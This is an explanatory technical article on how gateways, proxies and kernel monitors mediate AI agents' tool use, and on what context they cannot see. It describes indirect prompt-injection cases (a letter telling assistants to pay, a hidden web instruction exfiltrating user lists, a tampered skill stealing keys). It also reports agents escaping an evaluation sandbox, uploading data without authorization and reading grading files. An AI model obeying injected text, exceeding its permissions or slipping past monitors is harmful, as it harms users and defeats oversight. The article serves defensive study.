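# What tool gateways, proxies and kernel monitors cannot see of an AI agent's context

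## What is an external mediator, and what is it blind to?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as read files, search the web, send email or make payments. The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out the requested actions. Each request is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as an account number and an amount.

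An external mediator is any checkpoint that runs outside the harness process and can allow, change or refuse what the agent does. Companies already sell them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product that intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against written policies before letting it through. Such a checkpoint is hard for an agent to tamper with, but it has far less information than the harness, and some rules that people would like to impose on agents depend on the missing information.

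### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. Other harnesses work in much the same way.

1. The user types a message.
2. The harness builds the model's input. In Codex this is a list of items: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, the current working directory and, last, the user's message.
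3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. A call reaches Codex as a short record with the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier.
4. The harness dispatches the call, either by running a command itself or by sending the call to another service.
5. The harness appends the result to the input and queries the model again.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model writes a message to the user instead of another call. One user message can set off hundreds of calls. When the user replies, the harness includes the earlier messages, calls and results in the next input. Codex resends this whole list with every request rather than relying on OpenAI's server to store it. The harness therefore holds the full record of the session, while the tool called in step 4 receives only that one call. If the record outgrows the model's input limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

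### Where a checkpoint cuts into the loop

A tool gateway sits between the harness and the tools. It reads the call on its way out in step 4 and the result on its way back in step 5. Both are formatted according to the tool protocol, usually the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

A network proxy sits between the agent's machine and the internet. It handles all traffic leaving the machine, whether it comes from a tool call or from a program that the agent started. A kernel monitor runs in the core of the operating system, where it observes or restricts system calls, the requests any program makes to open a file, start another program or make a connection. It can observe the agent's loop only when a dispatched tool call causes activity on that machine. Coverage can therefore be incomplete. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's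 own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system with all of these in place, GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service. The agent works in a container, and the kernel enforces the boundaries between containers. The agent's internet traffic passes through a firewall that logs network destinations, and its tool calls pass through an MCP gateway that logs each invocation.

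GitHub also places a proxy between the agent and the language model, intercepting the loop between steps 2 and 3. If the harness works like Codex, the entire conversation passes through this proxy. GitHub uses it to keep the model provider's credentials out of the agent's container and to record request metadata.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers measure checkpoints like these against the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) proposed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. Anderson wrote the study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The threat was a user with legitimate access who writes a program to seize control of the machine. A reference monitor checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorized references. The list can be a matrix, with a row for each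 user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and privileges such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper proof, because a check that a program can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
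- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it works in every case.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a contemporary computer, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse in full. The second requirement is now called complete mediation.

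Work on agents treats the model as if it were a malicious user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a process, and that no guarantee should depend on the model behaving well. Prompt injection is a major reason. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, document or tool result that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The attack works because instructions and data reach the model in one stream of text, and no known method separates them reliably.

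That same weakness rules out writing the check into the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, points out that such a rule arrives in the same input as the data it should control, so the data can override it. A check in the harness's code avoids this problem, but the harness often shares a machine with the commands the agent runs. GitHub warns that a prompt-injected agent with a shell can read configuration files, login keys and the state of other processes. An agent that could also write to those places could edit the check.

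*aiAuthZ* (2026), the design of an authorization gateway, therefore treats everything on the agent's side of the gateway as untrusted, including the agent process and every call it sends. AWS justifies its own product similarly, saying that the model cannot circumvent a single checkpoint outside the agent and that reviewers can verify the checkpoint without reading the application's code. GitHub claims in its documentation that its lowest layer of protection holds even when a compromised component executes arbitrary code. That claim depends on there being no flaw in the firewall, gateway, container runtime, kernel, hypervisor or hardware, which is a lot to trust by Anderson's third requirement.

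Moving the monitor outside the agent helps protect it from tampering but does not by itself ensure complete mediation. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents an MCP proxy called ARM and assesses it against the classical properties of a reference monitor. ARM runs in its own process, and its policy consists of four deterministic layers that a reviewer can test separately. Its claim to complete mediation assumes that the deployment leaves no other path to the tools, but in practice another path often exists. *aiAuthZ* concedes that a harness with its built-in tools enabled can act without consulting the gateway, and leaves it to the operator to close that route.

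*Stop Means Stop* (2026) shows one way to close the network part of the route, using kernel hooks that refuse every outgoing connection except to the gateway's address. Indirect paths are harder to close. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to a failure of complete mediation, because the sandbox restricted direct connections but a shared service for downloading software packages could still send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf.

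### One payment, three histories

Suppose now that a gateway meets all three of Anderson's requirements, and that it guards an agent with access to a user's documents and bank account. The agent sends the following request, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down (the tool and the account are invented, and a block of routine metadata is left out):

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
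 "params": {"name": "send_payment",
            "arguments": {"account": "40-21-77 58213346",
                          "amount": "1250.00"}}}
```

At least three histories could lie behind it.

- The typed account: the user wrote the account number and the amount into the chat and asked the agent to pay.
- The invoice: the user wrote "pay the printer's invoice". The agent opened the invoice and copied the account and the amount from it.
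- The spending summary: the user asked only for a summary of last month's spending. Among the documents that the agent read was a letter from the same printer, with a line telling AI assistants to settle the balance at once, and the model obeyed.

The tool name and arguments are byte-for-byte identical in all three cases, and the rest of the request does not distinguish them. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. It may differ between sessions, but it does not show who chose the account. The metadata block gives the protocol version and the client program's name and capabilities. A model will not necessarily produce identical bytes each time (it could have written "1250"), but it can, and in the spending summary case the letter's author picks the account and the amount. A list of approved payees would not separate the cases either, because the account belongs to a genuine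 supplier in all three.

Most people would want the first payment to go through and the last one to fail. The invoice is harder to judge because a third party supplied the account there too. *SpanGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, offers a usable rule: a third party's directive counts as authorized only if the user's task delegated that decision to the third party, and only as far as the delegation went. A user who says "Pay the printer's invoice" leaves the account number to whoever wrote the invoice, while a user who asks for a summary delegates no payment. If the invoice also demanded a second payment to a different account, that demand would exceed the delegation, even though paying is the kind of action the user asked for.

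*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) requires both that the user's intent authorize the value of a sensitive argument and that the value come from a source acceptable for that argument's role. Where the software cannot resolve the user's intent, only values written in the request itself pass. Under this rule, the invoice payment depends on whether the software can work out that "the printer's invoice" covers the account number printed on it. The two rules could therefore give different results for this payment. But to apply either rule, a monitor needs the user's words and the source of the account number, and the request above contains neither.

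A check based only on this request must give the same answer for all three histories. Allowing the call lets through a payment instructed by the letter, while refusing it stops the user from paying a bill. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor on the agent's host machine, argues that yes-or-no monitors in general have this problem. Whether an action is authorized often depends on origins the monitor can only approximate and intentions nobody can specify to it in advance, so it errs towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

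Model Context Protocol (2026) removed its session identifier in the July 2026 release, so the protocol no longer links one request to another. A gateway has to keep its own records to connect a payment to an earlier document.

### The semantic gap

The policy "Pay only what the user asked you to pay" refers to a user, a request and the relation between that request and a payment, but the gateway has only a tool name and two strings. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap at the security boundary: people express a policy at one level of abstraction, and the system has to enforce it at another. The term "semantic gap" is older than agents and is familiar from virtual machine introspection, the practice of inspecting a running virtual machine from outside.

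Conventional computers have the same difficulty and handle it with layers. The kernel controls which programs may write to which files, and the browser, one layer up, controls which cookies go to which website. Cookies do not exist at the kernel's level, so the browser enforces the rule about them. An agent, the paper argues, lacks such layers. It turns an English sentence directly into a tool call, with no intermediate stage where anyone could apply a rule about the invoice the user meant.

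The harness is arguably such a stage, since it sits between the sentence and the call and holds the whole conversation, but the external monitor was meant to avoid relying on the harness. The harness also holds mostly text. In Codex, the record of a call has no field for where each argument came from, so even there someone would have to reconstruct the source of the account number from the surrounding messages.

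A second cause of the gap is that an agent's job isn't fixed in advance. A user describes the job in a sentence and may change it with the next one, so an administrator who writes gateway rules beforehand cannot know what the user will ask for. An Android app, by contrast, does a fixed job, so its developer can choose permissions from a standard list and present them for approval at installation.

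Three things are missing at the checkpoint: the conversation, including any approval the user gave in it; the task the user set; and the origin of each argument. MCP excludes the conversation by design. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists among its design principles that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation, and that the full history stays with the host, the application that contains the harness. This protects users, since a weather service doesn't need to read what somebody asked about their health. A gateway on the same connection reads the same messages as the servers behind it, so it can't read the whole conversation either, and any scheme that sends it the conversation gives up some of that protection.

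## What did virtual machine introspection learn about monitoring from outside?

Long before anyone put a gateway in front of an AI agent, security researchers used virtual machines to try to monitor whole operating systems from outside. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. The program that imitates it is called a hypervisor, and the operating system running inside is called the guest. One physical computer can run several guests, and the hypervisor keeps them apart and relays their requests to the real hardware.

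In 2001 two researchers at the University of Michigan proposed moving ordinary operating systems into virtual machines so that security services, such as logging, could run underneath them. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off its log, but can't reach a log kept by the hypervisor, even by replacing the whole guest operating system.

The proposal also described a difficulty, which it called the semantic gap. Files, users and processes exist only in the guest's own software. A service running beneath that software sees disk blocks, memory and processor registers, so it must reconstruct files from disk blocks before it can reason about them. Some services don't have this problem. A log for replaying everything a guest did needs a starting snapshot, the input from outside and the exact timing of certain events, none of which requires knowing what a file is.

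Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), applied the idea to software that looks for signs of a break-in. Until then, designers had to put such a detector either on the host or on the network. On the host, it could inspect programs and files, but an intruder who controlled the host could blind it or make it report false data. On the network, it was harder to attack but had to infer everything from traffic. Garfinkel and Rosenblum used the hypervisor to isolate their detector from the guest while still giving it the guest's entire state, including registers, memory and storage, an approach they called virtual machine introspection. The hypervisor can also halt the guest at chosen moments, such as when the guest tries to overwrite protected memory, so the detector can block some actions as well as report them.

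Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small also looked easier to meet. In *SoK* (2014), a survey of introspection research, Jain, Baig and colleagues counted 0.5 million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. Between 2006 and early 2014, people reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux. But Xen's half a million lines would still be hard to verify completely.

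### Listing a guest's processes from raw memory

Suppose an administrator wants to know which processes (running programs) a guest has. Inside the guest, the command `ps` gets the answer from the kernel. The hypervisor has only the guest's registers and a very long row of bytes. Jain and colleagues use this case to explain the gap, and for a Linux guest the work goes roughly like this:

1. Find the address where the kernel's list of processes begins. The kernel's symbol table gives it under the name `init_task`.
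2. Translate that address into a place in physical memory. This takes the guest's page tables, and a processor register holds their location.
3. Lay the definition of a process record, called `task_struct`, over the bytes at that place, and read the process's number and owner at the right offsets.
4. Follow the record's pointer to the next record, and repeat until the list ends.

Nothing in the bytes marks where a record starts or what a field means. Four bytes with the hexadecimal values `E2 04 00 00` make the number 1250 on an ordinary PC, but that could be a process number, a user number, a length or half of a memory address. Telling which requires the definition of `task_struct` for that kernel. In Linux 3.10 the record had more than 50 fields, many of them pointers to other records. A new version of Linux comes out every two or three months, and a different compiler can rearrange the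 same record, so an offset that is right for one kernel may point to a different field in the next.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum handled this in their prototype, Livewire, with a separate component called the OS interface library. They built it from `crash`, an existing tool for examining the memory of a failed Linux system, which takes the record layouts from debugging information in the kernel file. The library let someone writing a security policy request a list of processes without having to interpret the bytes in memory.

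Livewire could then check the guest's reports against its memory, which a detector inside the guest could not do reliably. Its "lie detector" requested the process list through the guest's ordinary commands, built a second list from memory, and raised an alarm if the two differed. The comparison was especially effective against the rootkits (tools that conceal an intruder's presence) in the test, all of which could hide processes.

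### Four ways to supply the missing knowledge

The earliest tools depended on experts who studied a kernel and wrote down its record layouts by hand. Keeping those layouts up to date was a lot of work. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 records of 231 types in the core of one running Linux kernel, and any kernel update could change some of them.

*Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues) generates introspection tools from recordings instead. *Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) explains the method. An expert runs a program such as `ps` inside a trusted guest while Virtuoso records the instructions that the whole system executes. Virtuoso then picks out the instructions that produced the program's output and turns them into a program that does the same job from outside. The expert doesn't have to decode the kernel's data structures, because the recording captures the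 kernel code that already handles them correctly. But it captures only the paths taken during training, so if another guest's data leads to a branch that didn't run then, the generated program has no instructions for it.

Fu and Lin avoided this with VMST, which runs the original code rather than an extract. The user installs a trusted copy of the guest's operating system in a second virtual machine and runs the ordinary `ps` there. The trusted kernel's code runs as usual, but VMST fetches the data relevant to the query from the monitored guest's memory, so the unmodified `ps` lists that guest's processes.

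The hard part is choosing what to redirect. Redirecting the kernel's stack would crash the trusted kernel, and redirecting its code would bring in software from the untrusted guest. VMST therefore redirects only certain data reads, and only during the system calls that belong to the query. If the trusted kernel writes to redirected data, it changes a private copy and not the monitored guest. Fu and Lin tested VMST with 15 common utilities and 20 Linux kernels, and measured an average overhead of 9.3 times compared with running the same programs normally. VMST can't inspect data that the guest has moved from memory to disk.

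Lares keeps part of the monitoring mechanism inside the guest. A kernel contains many hooks, which are pointers to the function it should call at a given point, such as when a program lists a directory. A check placed at a hook runs immediately and receives the kernel's own description of the event, but an intruder who can overwrite the pointer can bypass the check. According to Jain and colleagues, Lares protects the memory pages that contain the hooks. This makes it slow, because the same pages contain ordinary data, such as file sizes, that the guest has to keep updating. HookSafe, another system, moves the hooks into a separate read-only area.

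Interception of this kind matters because reading memory is usually too slow to prevent an intrusion. Searching a guest's memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most tools search at intervals and find an intrusion afterwards, if it left a lasting trace. All the systems in the survey that could prevent a violation, rather than only detect one, intercepted events as they happened.

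### When the guest falsifies what the monitor reads

Researchers put the monitor outside the guest because an intruder might control the guest, but each of these four methods still relies on the guest in some way. Hand-written layouts and recorded code work only if the running kernel arranges its data as expected. VMST's `ps` reports whatever records it finds. Protecting hooks helps only if the kernel was sound when the protection began, and even a protected check inside the guest may have to get its list of processes from the guest's kernel.

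Garfinkel and Rosenblum treated all information from the guest as "tainted", meaning it might be false or even crafted to crash the program reading it. They acknowledged that an intruder who reorganized the kernel's records could mislead the interface library. In *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, Srivastava, Singh and Giffin objected more strongly that introspection reintroduces the trust in the vulnerable kernel that moving the monitor outside was supposed to remove. They tested XenAccess, a public introspection library, and hid a process, a kernel module and a set of altered programs from it.

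A guest can mislead an outside monitor by falsifying a record that the guest doesn't depend on. Linux keeps one list of processes for reporting and a separate structure for deciding what runs next, so a process removed from the reporting list can keep running. A hostile kernel can also change the layout of its records after the monitor has learned it, so the monitor reads the wrong fields. It can also behave normally during each search and misbehave between searches.

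One partial defence is to rely on data that the guest cannot falsify without harming itself. Jain and colleagues describe tools that change the fields of a kernel record one at a time, in a test machine, to find which changes crash the kernel. An intruder can't safely tamper with those fields, so the tools use them to recognize records an intruder has tried to disguise.

Srivastava and colleagues built a monitor, Wizard, that uses events the hypervisor can observe directly instead of reading the guest's records. It compares the requests that applications make to the kernel with the hardware accesses that follow. Wizard detected a keylogger, which secretly records what a user types, from the extra hardware accesses it caused. Monitoring slowed guest applications by between 0 and 25 percent. Wizard was an early prototype tested against only this one attack, so the result shows that the approach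 can work but not how much it would catch.

Jain and colleagues concluded that researchers had been using one name, the semantic gap, for two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of reconstructing an honest guest's state, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the problem of getting a true picture from a guest that may be hostile, which they considered open in 2014. Every existing solution they surveyed depended on the guest being benign, and many of the papers did not state this assumption. A tool that closed the strong gap would have to work even if the guest had behaved abnormally during the tool's learning phase. Any conclusions drawn from the guest's source code would also have to be checked against the running system.

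Jain and colleagues suggested making the guest supply evidence that the hypervisor can check. In InkTag, a trusted application asks the operating system to load a file into its memory and separately tells the hypervisor what it asked for. The operating system must then report which request each change to memory serves, and the hypervisor checks the loaded contents against stored hashes (short fingerprints) of the file, so a false report fails. This requires an application that the hypervisor can trust, and they point out that there isn't one in the problems introspection is meant to solve.

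### A second copy drifts from the original

A monitor can also make mistakes when everything it reads is true. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) gives the example of Janus, a tool for confining a single program. Janus intercepts the program's system calls and allows or refuses them, much as a firewall does with network traffic. The decision often depends on earlier calls, and at first Janus kept its own record of them.

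TCP and UDP are the internet's two main transport protocols. Suppose a web server is allowed to accept traffic on port 80 over TCP but not over UDP. It is still allowed to create UDP sockets (endpoints for network traffic) for other purposes, such as looking up addresses. The kernel identifies each socket by a number.

1. The program creates a UDP socket, and the kernel numbers it 6. Janus notes that 6 is UDP.
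2. The program creates a TCP socket, number 7. Janus notes that 7 is TCP.
3. The program closes socket 7.
4. The program makes a call, `dup2`, that turns 7 into a second name for socket 6. Janus takes no note of this call, so its records still list 7 as TCP.
5. The program asks to attach 7 to port 80. Janus looks up 7, finds TCP and allows it.

The program now has a UDP socket on port 80, which the policy forbids. Janus recorded each note correctly at the time, but it did not account for every call that could change which socket a number refers to. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had read it, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later.

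Janus's developers could have added `dup2` and every similar call to the bookkeeping. Instead, they had Janus query the kernel for the socket's type whenever it needed it. Garfinkel advises against keeping a copy of another program's state where this is avoidable, and recommends policies that need as little state as possible.

The same advice applies to copying another program's rules of interpretation. Janus had to work out which file a path such as `../foo` referred to, and its own version of the kernel's procedure missed some cases. On Linux, for example, `/proc/self/cwd` means the current directory of the process that reads it, so a monitor that looks up this path for another program gets its own directory instead. The eventual fix was to have the kernel resolve the path for the monitored process.

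A monitor's decision can be correct when it is made but wrong by the time the kernel acts on it. After Janus approved the opening of a file, another process could change what the file's name referred to before the kernel opened it. Janus dealt with part of this problem by copying a system call's arguments into protected memory before checking them, so that the kernel would act on the same text Janus had approved.

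### Uninterpreted and absent information

The hypervisor can read every byte of the guest but has to work out what the bytes mean. A tool gateway has nearly the opposite problem, because MCP's named fields identify which string is the account and which is the amount, but the gateway never receives the user's message.

Most of the engineering progress in introspection therefore doesn't carry over to gateways. Virtuoso and VMST interpret data that a monitor already has, but a gateway has no copy of the conversation to interpret. More work on interpretation can't recover a sentence the gateway never received, because different sentences can lead to the same request, as with the three payments.

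A gateway is more like the network detector that Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted to improve on, which was well isolated but limited to passing traffic. They did so by moving the monitor to a position with access to everything. Some external mediators for agents have, or could have, such a position. GitHub's proxy in front of the language model can carry the whole conversation, and a hypervisor beneath the machine that runs the harness could read the harness's memory. The older research applies more directly to these monitors, which have access to the conversation but only as uninterpreted data. They may still have no way to determine where a value came from, which the harness itself often doesn't record.

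Introspection can also lack the information it needs. Jain and colleagues describe a malicious kernel module that places data directly in the queue for outgoing network traffic, at a point where the kernel no longer records which process the data came from. A snapshot of memory would not reliably reveal the sender, however well a tool interprets it. Continuous monitoring could help by observing the earlier steps, but it adds much more overhead. A stateful gateway, which stores earlier calls and results, has a similar advantage. If the invoice came through it, the gateway can find the account number there when the payment call arrives. It still has no record of what the user typed, because that never passed through it.

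The warning about renewed trust does apply to agents. If the harness sends the gateway the missing conversation, the gateway relies on information from the side it is supposed to check, as a virtual machine monitor does when it relies on the guest's kernel. If a prompt injection has misled the model but left the harness's code intact, the harness can still forward the conversation accurately, and the problem resembles the weak gap. If the agent has a shell it could use to alter the harness, the problem is the strong gap. In both cases the gateway has to treat the text as tainted, because even an accurate copy contains whatever an attacker wrote in the documents the agent read.

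A tool call is more reliable evidence for a gateway than a guest's process list is for a hypervisor. A guest can falsify the list because it doesn't need the list to run a process, but an agent can't disguise the account number in a payment request this way, because the bank will pay the account that the request names. The gateway and the tool act on the same facts as long as the gateway passes on exactly what it checked and reads it the same way the tool does. The gateway can also check every call before it takes effect, whereas Jain and colleagues consider the overhead of checking every memory write prohibitive for a hypervisor.

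Any copy a gateway keeps can go out of date. An agent may change a file with a tool built into the harness, which leaves the gateway's record of the file outdated, as Janus's note about socket 7 was. If somebody gives the gateway a copy of the conversation, the user may withdraw an approval in the next message, which that copy won't include. The harness may also compact the conversation by replacing earlier turns with a model-written summary, and the agent then acts on text the gateway has never received.

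Garfinkel's remedy, querying the party that holds the original, can supply some of the context a gateway lacks. For example, a gateway can check with the bank whether an invoice has already been paid. But the current conversation is held in the harness. Janus could rely on information from the kernel because the kernel was not the program under suspicion, and a gateway may not be able to rely on the harness in the same way.

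## What does each kind of external mediator see?

An external mediator receives only the data that passes through its position. How much that data reveals about the user's request depends on the position and on whether encryption hides the contents.

### The kernel

For each system call, a kernel monitor gets the identity of the process and its parent, the account the process runs under, and the arguments, such as a file path or a command line. It gets this information for every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, so in this respect it has more information than the harness.

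*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tampered skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The skill tells the agent to run a script that supposedly refreshes a cache. The harness's log contains a single command that finished without an error. The kernel's log also shows `curl`, a data-transfer program, opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside server.

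A kernel monitor has much less information about content. The harness encrypts its web traffic before passing it to the kernel, so the system calls carry only scrambled bytes. AgentSpy also leaves out most reads and writes to open files, because they are very frequent and the call that opened the file already provided its name. Its log can show that an agent opened an invoice, but not the account number in it.

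AgentSpy tests an agent by running it in an isolated virtual machine, recording its activity and reporting what it finds, without blocking anything. Its security analysis applies fixed rules that each examine a single system call. The rules cover reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that aren't on an allow list.

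Bühler and colleagues tested the rules on five attacks from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of malicious skills. The attacks were stealing data, destroying data, denial of service, installing malware and planting a backdoor. For each attack, they ran Codex five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. Codex carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those 18. AgentSpy raised no alerts in the other 32 runs.

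All four misses were the backdoor. The malicious script added a Git remote, an address to which the project's code can be sent, to the project's configuration. The configuration is in the working folder, where the agent may write, and the agent never sent anything to the new address. Developers often add remotes for good reasons, so the same write is harmless in one task and an attack in another. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule for tasks that have no reason to add a remote, but somebody who knows the task has to choose that rule. With only one attack per category, the detection rate is weak evidence about attacks in general. The cause of the misses would affect any monitor that has access to the system calls but not the task.

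A second analysis in AgentSpy examines how agents solve ordinary tasks, reducing each run to counts of the commands executed, files used and hosts contacted. Bühler and colleagues ran three models three times each on 77 tasks. In 92.2 percent of comparisons, three runs of the same task resembled each other more than the runs in a set that included another task's runs did, so the counts reflect the agent's task.

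Two of the researchers then read the reports for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests. They flagged 16 for activity unrelated to the task. In six cases, the agent had read the files that grade its work. The researchers had to judge for themselves whether activity was related to the task, and where the agent's intent was unclear, they looked it up in the harness's own log.

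### Joining the kernel's events to the model's words

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, try to recover the missing context without changing the harness. They use eBPF, a way of loading small, verified programs into a running Linux kernel, and proceed in four steps:

1. Probes on the encryption library's functions copy the prompts before encryption and the replies after decryption.
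2. Other probes record process starts, file openings and connections. A filter keeps only the events that come from the agent or the programs it started.
3. A program links each reply to the events that follow it. It uses the family tree of processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and text matches, such as a file name in the reply that reappears in a system call.
4. A second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst, reads the combined log and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

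In AgentSight's security test, the user asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent obeyed it by sending the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model gave a high-confidence attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

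The other two tests concerned performance. AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating the same failed web search, and in a team of six coding agents it found delays caused by agents waiting for the same files. Each of the three tests was a single case, and Zheng and colleagues give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

AgentSight still has to infer which reply caused which action. If a script acts long after the time window closes, process ancestry ties the action to the agent but not to a particular reply. AgentSight also relies on the second model to judge whether the action suits the task. That model reads text that an attacker may have written, and Bühler and colleagues warn that such text can mislead it. The analysis runs asynchronously, so a verdict may arrive after the data has left the machine.

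Neither tool appears to slow agents much. AgentSight added 3.4, 4.9 and 0.4 percent to the running time of three coding jobs, an average of 2.9 percent. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, but running times varied so much that their test could have detected only a large slowdown.

### The network egress proxy

An egress proxy (a network proxy for outgoing traffic) can usually see the destination name, time and amount of data for an ordinary encrypted connection, but not the page requested or the text sent. To let the proxy read the contents, the operator installs a certificate that makes programs on the machine accept it in place of the real website. The proxy then decrypts, inspects and re-encrypts the traffic. Programs that accept only the website's own certificate will refuse to connect.

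A log of destinations alone can reveal very little. In 46 of the 77 tasks in the AgentSpy experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, no run contacted any host except the model provider, so an egress proxy without decryption would have logged only connections to that provider.

Destinations can also give the wrong impression. In one task, an agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. During one run, it contacted the search engine DuckDuckGo, and the assessors counted this as unrequested network access. According to the harness's log, the agent had first looked up the suspicious titles in Crossref, a registry of publications, and tried a web search after finding only approximate matches. The search looks like part of the task, even though nobody had told the agent to use a search engine.

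Bühler and colleagues also recount two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent uploaded data to a public paste service without authorization to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In the other, the task restricted agents building a spreadsheet together to local files, but a fault kept them from reading each other's files, and they exchanged the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. An allow list of destinations that omitted those services could have stopped both uploads. If another task had required the services to be on the list, the destination alone would not have been enough to tell a permitted upload from a forbidden one.

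An egress proxy that decrypts traffic can read the tool calls and model traffic that leave the machine, which is much of what the next two positions receive. It cannot see the messages that the harness exchanges through a local pipe with a tool on the same machine.

### The tool gateway

A tool gateway gets the call, its result and the request's metadata block. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July revision, requires only two things in that block, the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Clients should also give their name and version, and may add a trace identifier, which developers use to follow one operation across several services.

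The sender fills in all of this metadata. The protocol doesn't verify the client's name, and Model Context Protocol says implementations should not rely on it for security decisions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says the July revision also requires headers on web connections that repeat the method and the tool's name. A gateway that reads only the headers could approve one tool while the body of the request calls another, so it has to check that the headers match the body.

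The access token is the part of a request that a gateway can authenticate. Under the authorization rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), a protected server accepts requests with a token from an authorization server, which interacts with the user if necessary. A valid token shows that the client may act on behalf of a particular account holder. It would be equally valid for the payments involving the typed account, the invoice and the spending summary, because the same user's agent sends all three. Tools on local pipes instead take their credentials from the machine's environment.

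The gateway can't treat a connection as a conversation either. Clients may mix requests from unrelated tasks on one connection, and the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating a connection as a session. If a server needs to link calls, it issues an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A trace identifier could also group the calls of one task or show which agent started which, but only if the harness sets it for that purpose and the gateway trusts it.

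Some approvals pass through the gateway. A server that needs more information can answer a call with a question for the user. Under the July revision, the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached, so a gateway on that connection can read the question and the answer. Approvals that the harness requests on its own, or that the user types into the chat, don't take this route. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, adds that a correctly signed approval shows that nobody altered it or moved it to another request, but not that a person reviewed the action.

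The protocol also has no field for data sensitivity. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that a server cannot declare what class of data it is cleared to handle, so the harness cannot check that clearance against the data it is about to send. Metere's company ships an extension that adds such a declaration, but the protocol's July revision still reserves no metadata keys for sensitivity, the task or the conversation. A proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations was a draft in March (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers can already describe their tools with annotations, but these are hints that clients must treat as untrusted by default.

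Gateway rules can use facts from outside the request if someone has recorded them beforehand. Liu built a gateway whose rules check the authenticated caller, the operation, the resource it would actually affect, and a list of grants with their scopes, expiry dates and revocations. The rules can also require approval for operations with side effects. They can block a secret from being sent to an unauthorized destination even if the user clicked "yes" in a misleading dialogue box. But they can't detect a secret sent as an ordinary string to an authorized destination, because the string has no label showing where it came from.

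### The proxy on the model's API

A proxy between the harness and the language model receives the most context. Harnesses such as Codex resend the conversation with every request, so the proxy receives it each time. It also receives the model's reply, including any new tool call, before the harness can act on it. If the harness instead relies on the model provider to store the conversation, only new messages pass through the proxy.

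*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes a proxy that PayPal built on Envoy, an open-source network proxy. PayPal's proxy serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. A control service receives the whole request because the body contains the model's name. It authenticates the caller, checks whether they may use that model, and applies spending limits. A filter inside Envoy then translates the request into the chosen provider's format, and the reply streams back through the same filter.

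The whole conversation is available at this point, but PayPal's spending rules use hardly any of it. They depend on the caller, the model, the caller's usage tier and place in the organization, the amount spent so far, and any pause or time window that applies. For some applications, a separate check searches prompts for personal and payment data, which it can block, mask or replace. It does not test whether the user asked for an action. PayPal controls access to tools in a separate MCP product.

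In a benchmark, the proxy added a median of 4 milliseconds before the request reached the model, not counting any work on the reply. To refuse a tool call, a proxy at this position would have to hold back part of the reply until it had read the complete call. PayPal's design doesn't do this by default, so that replies can stream without delay.

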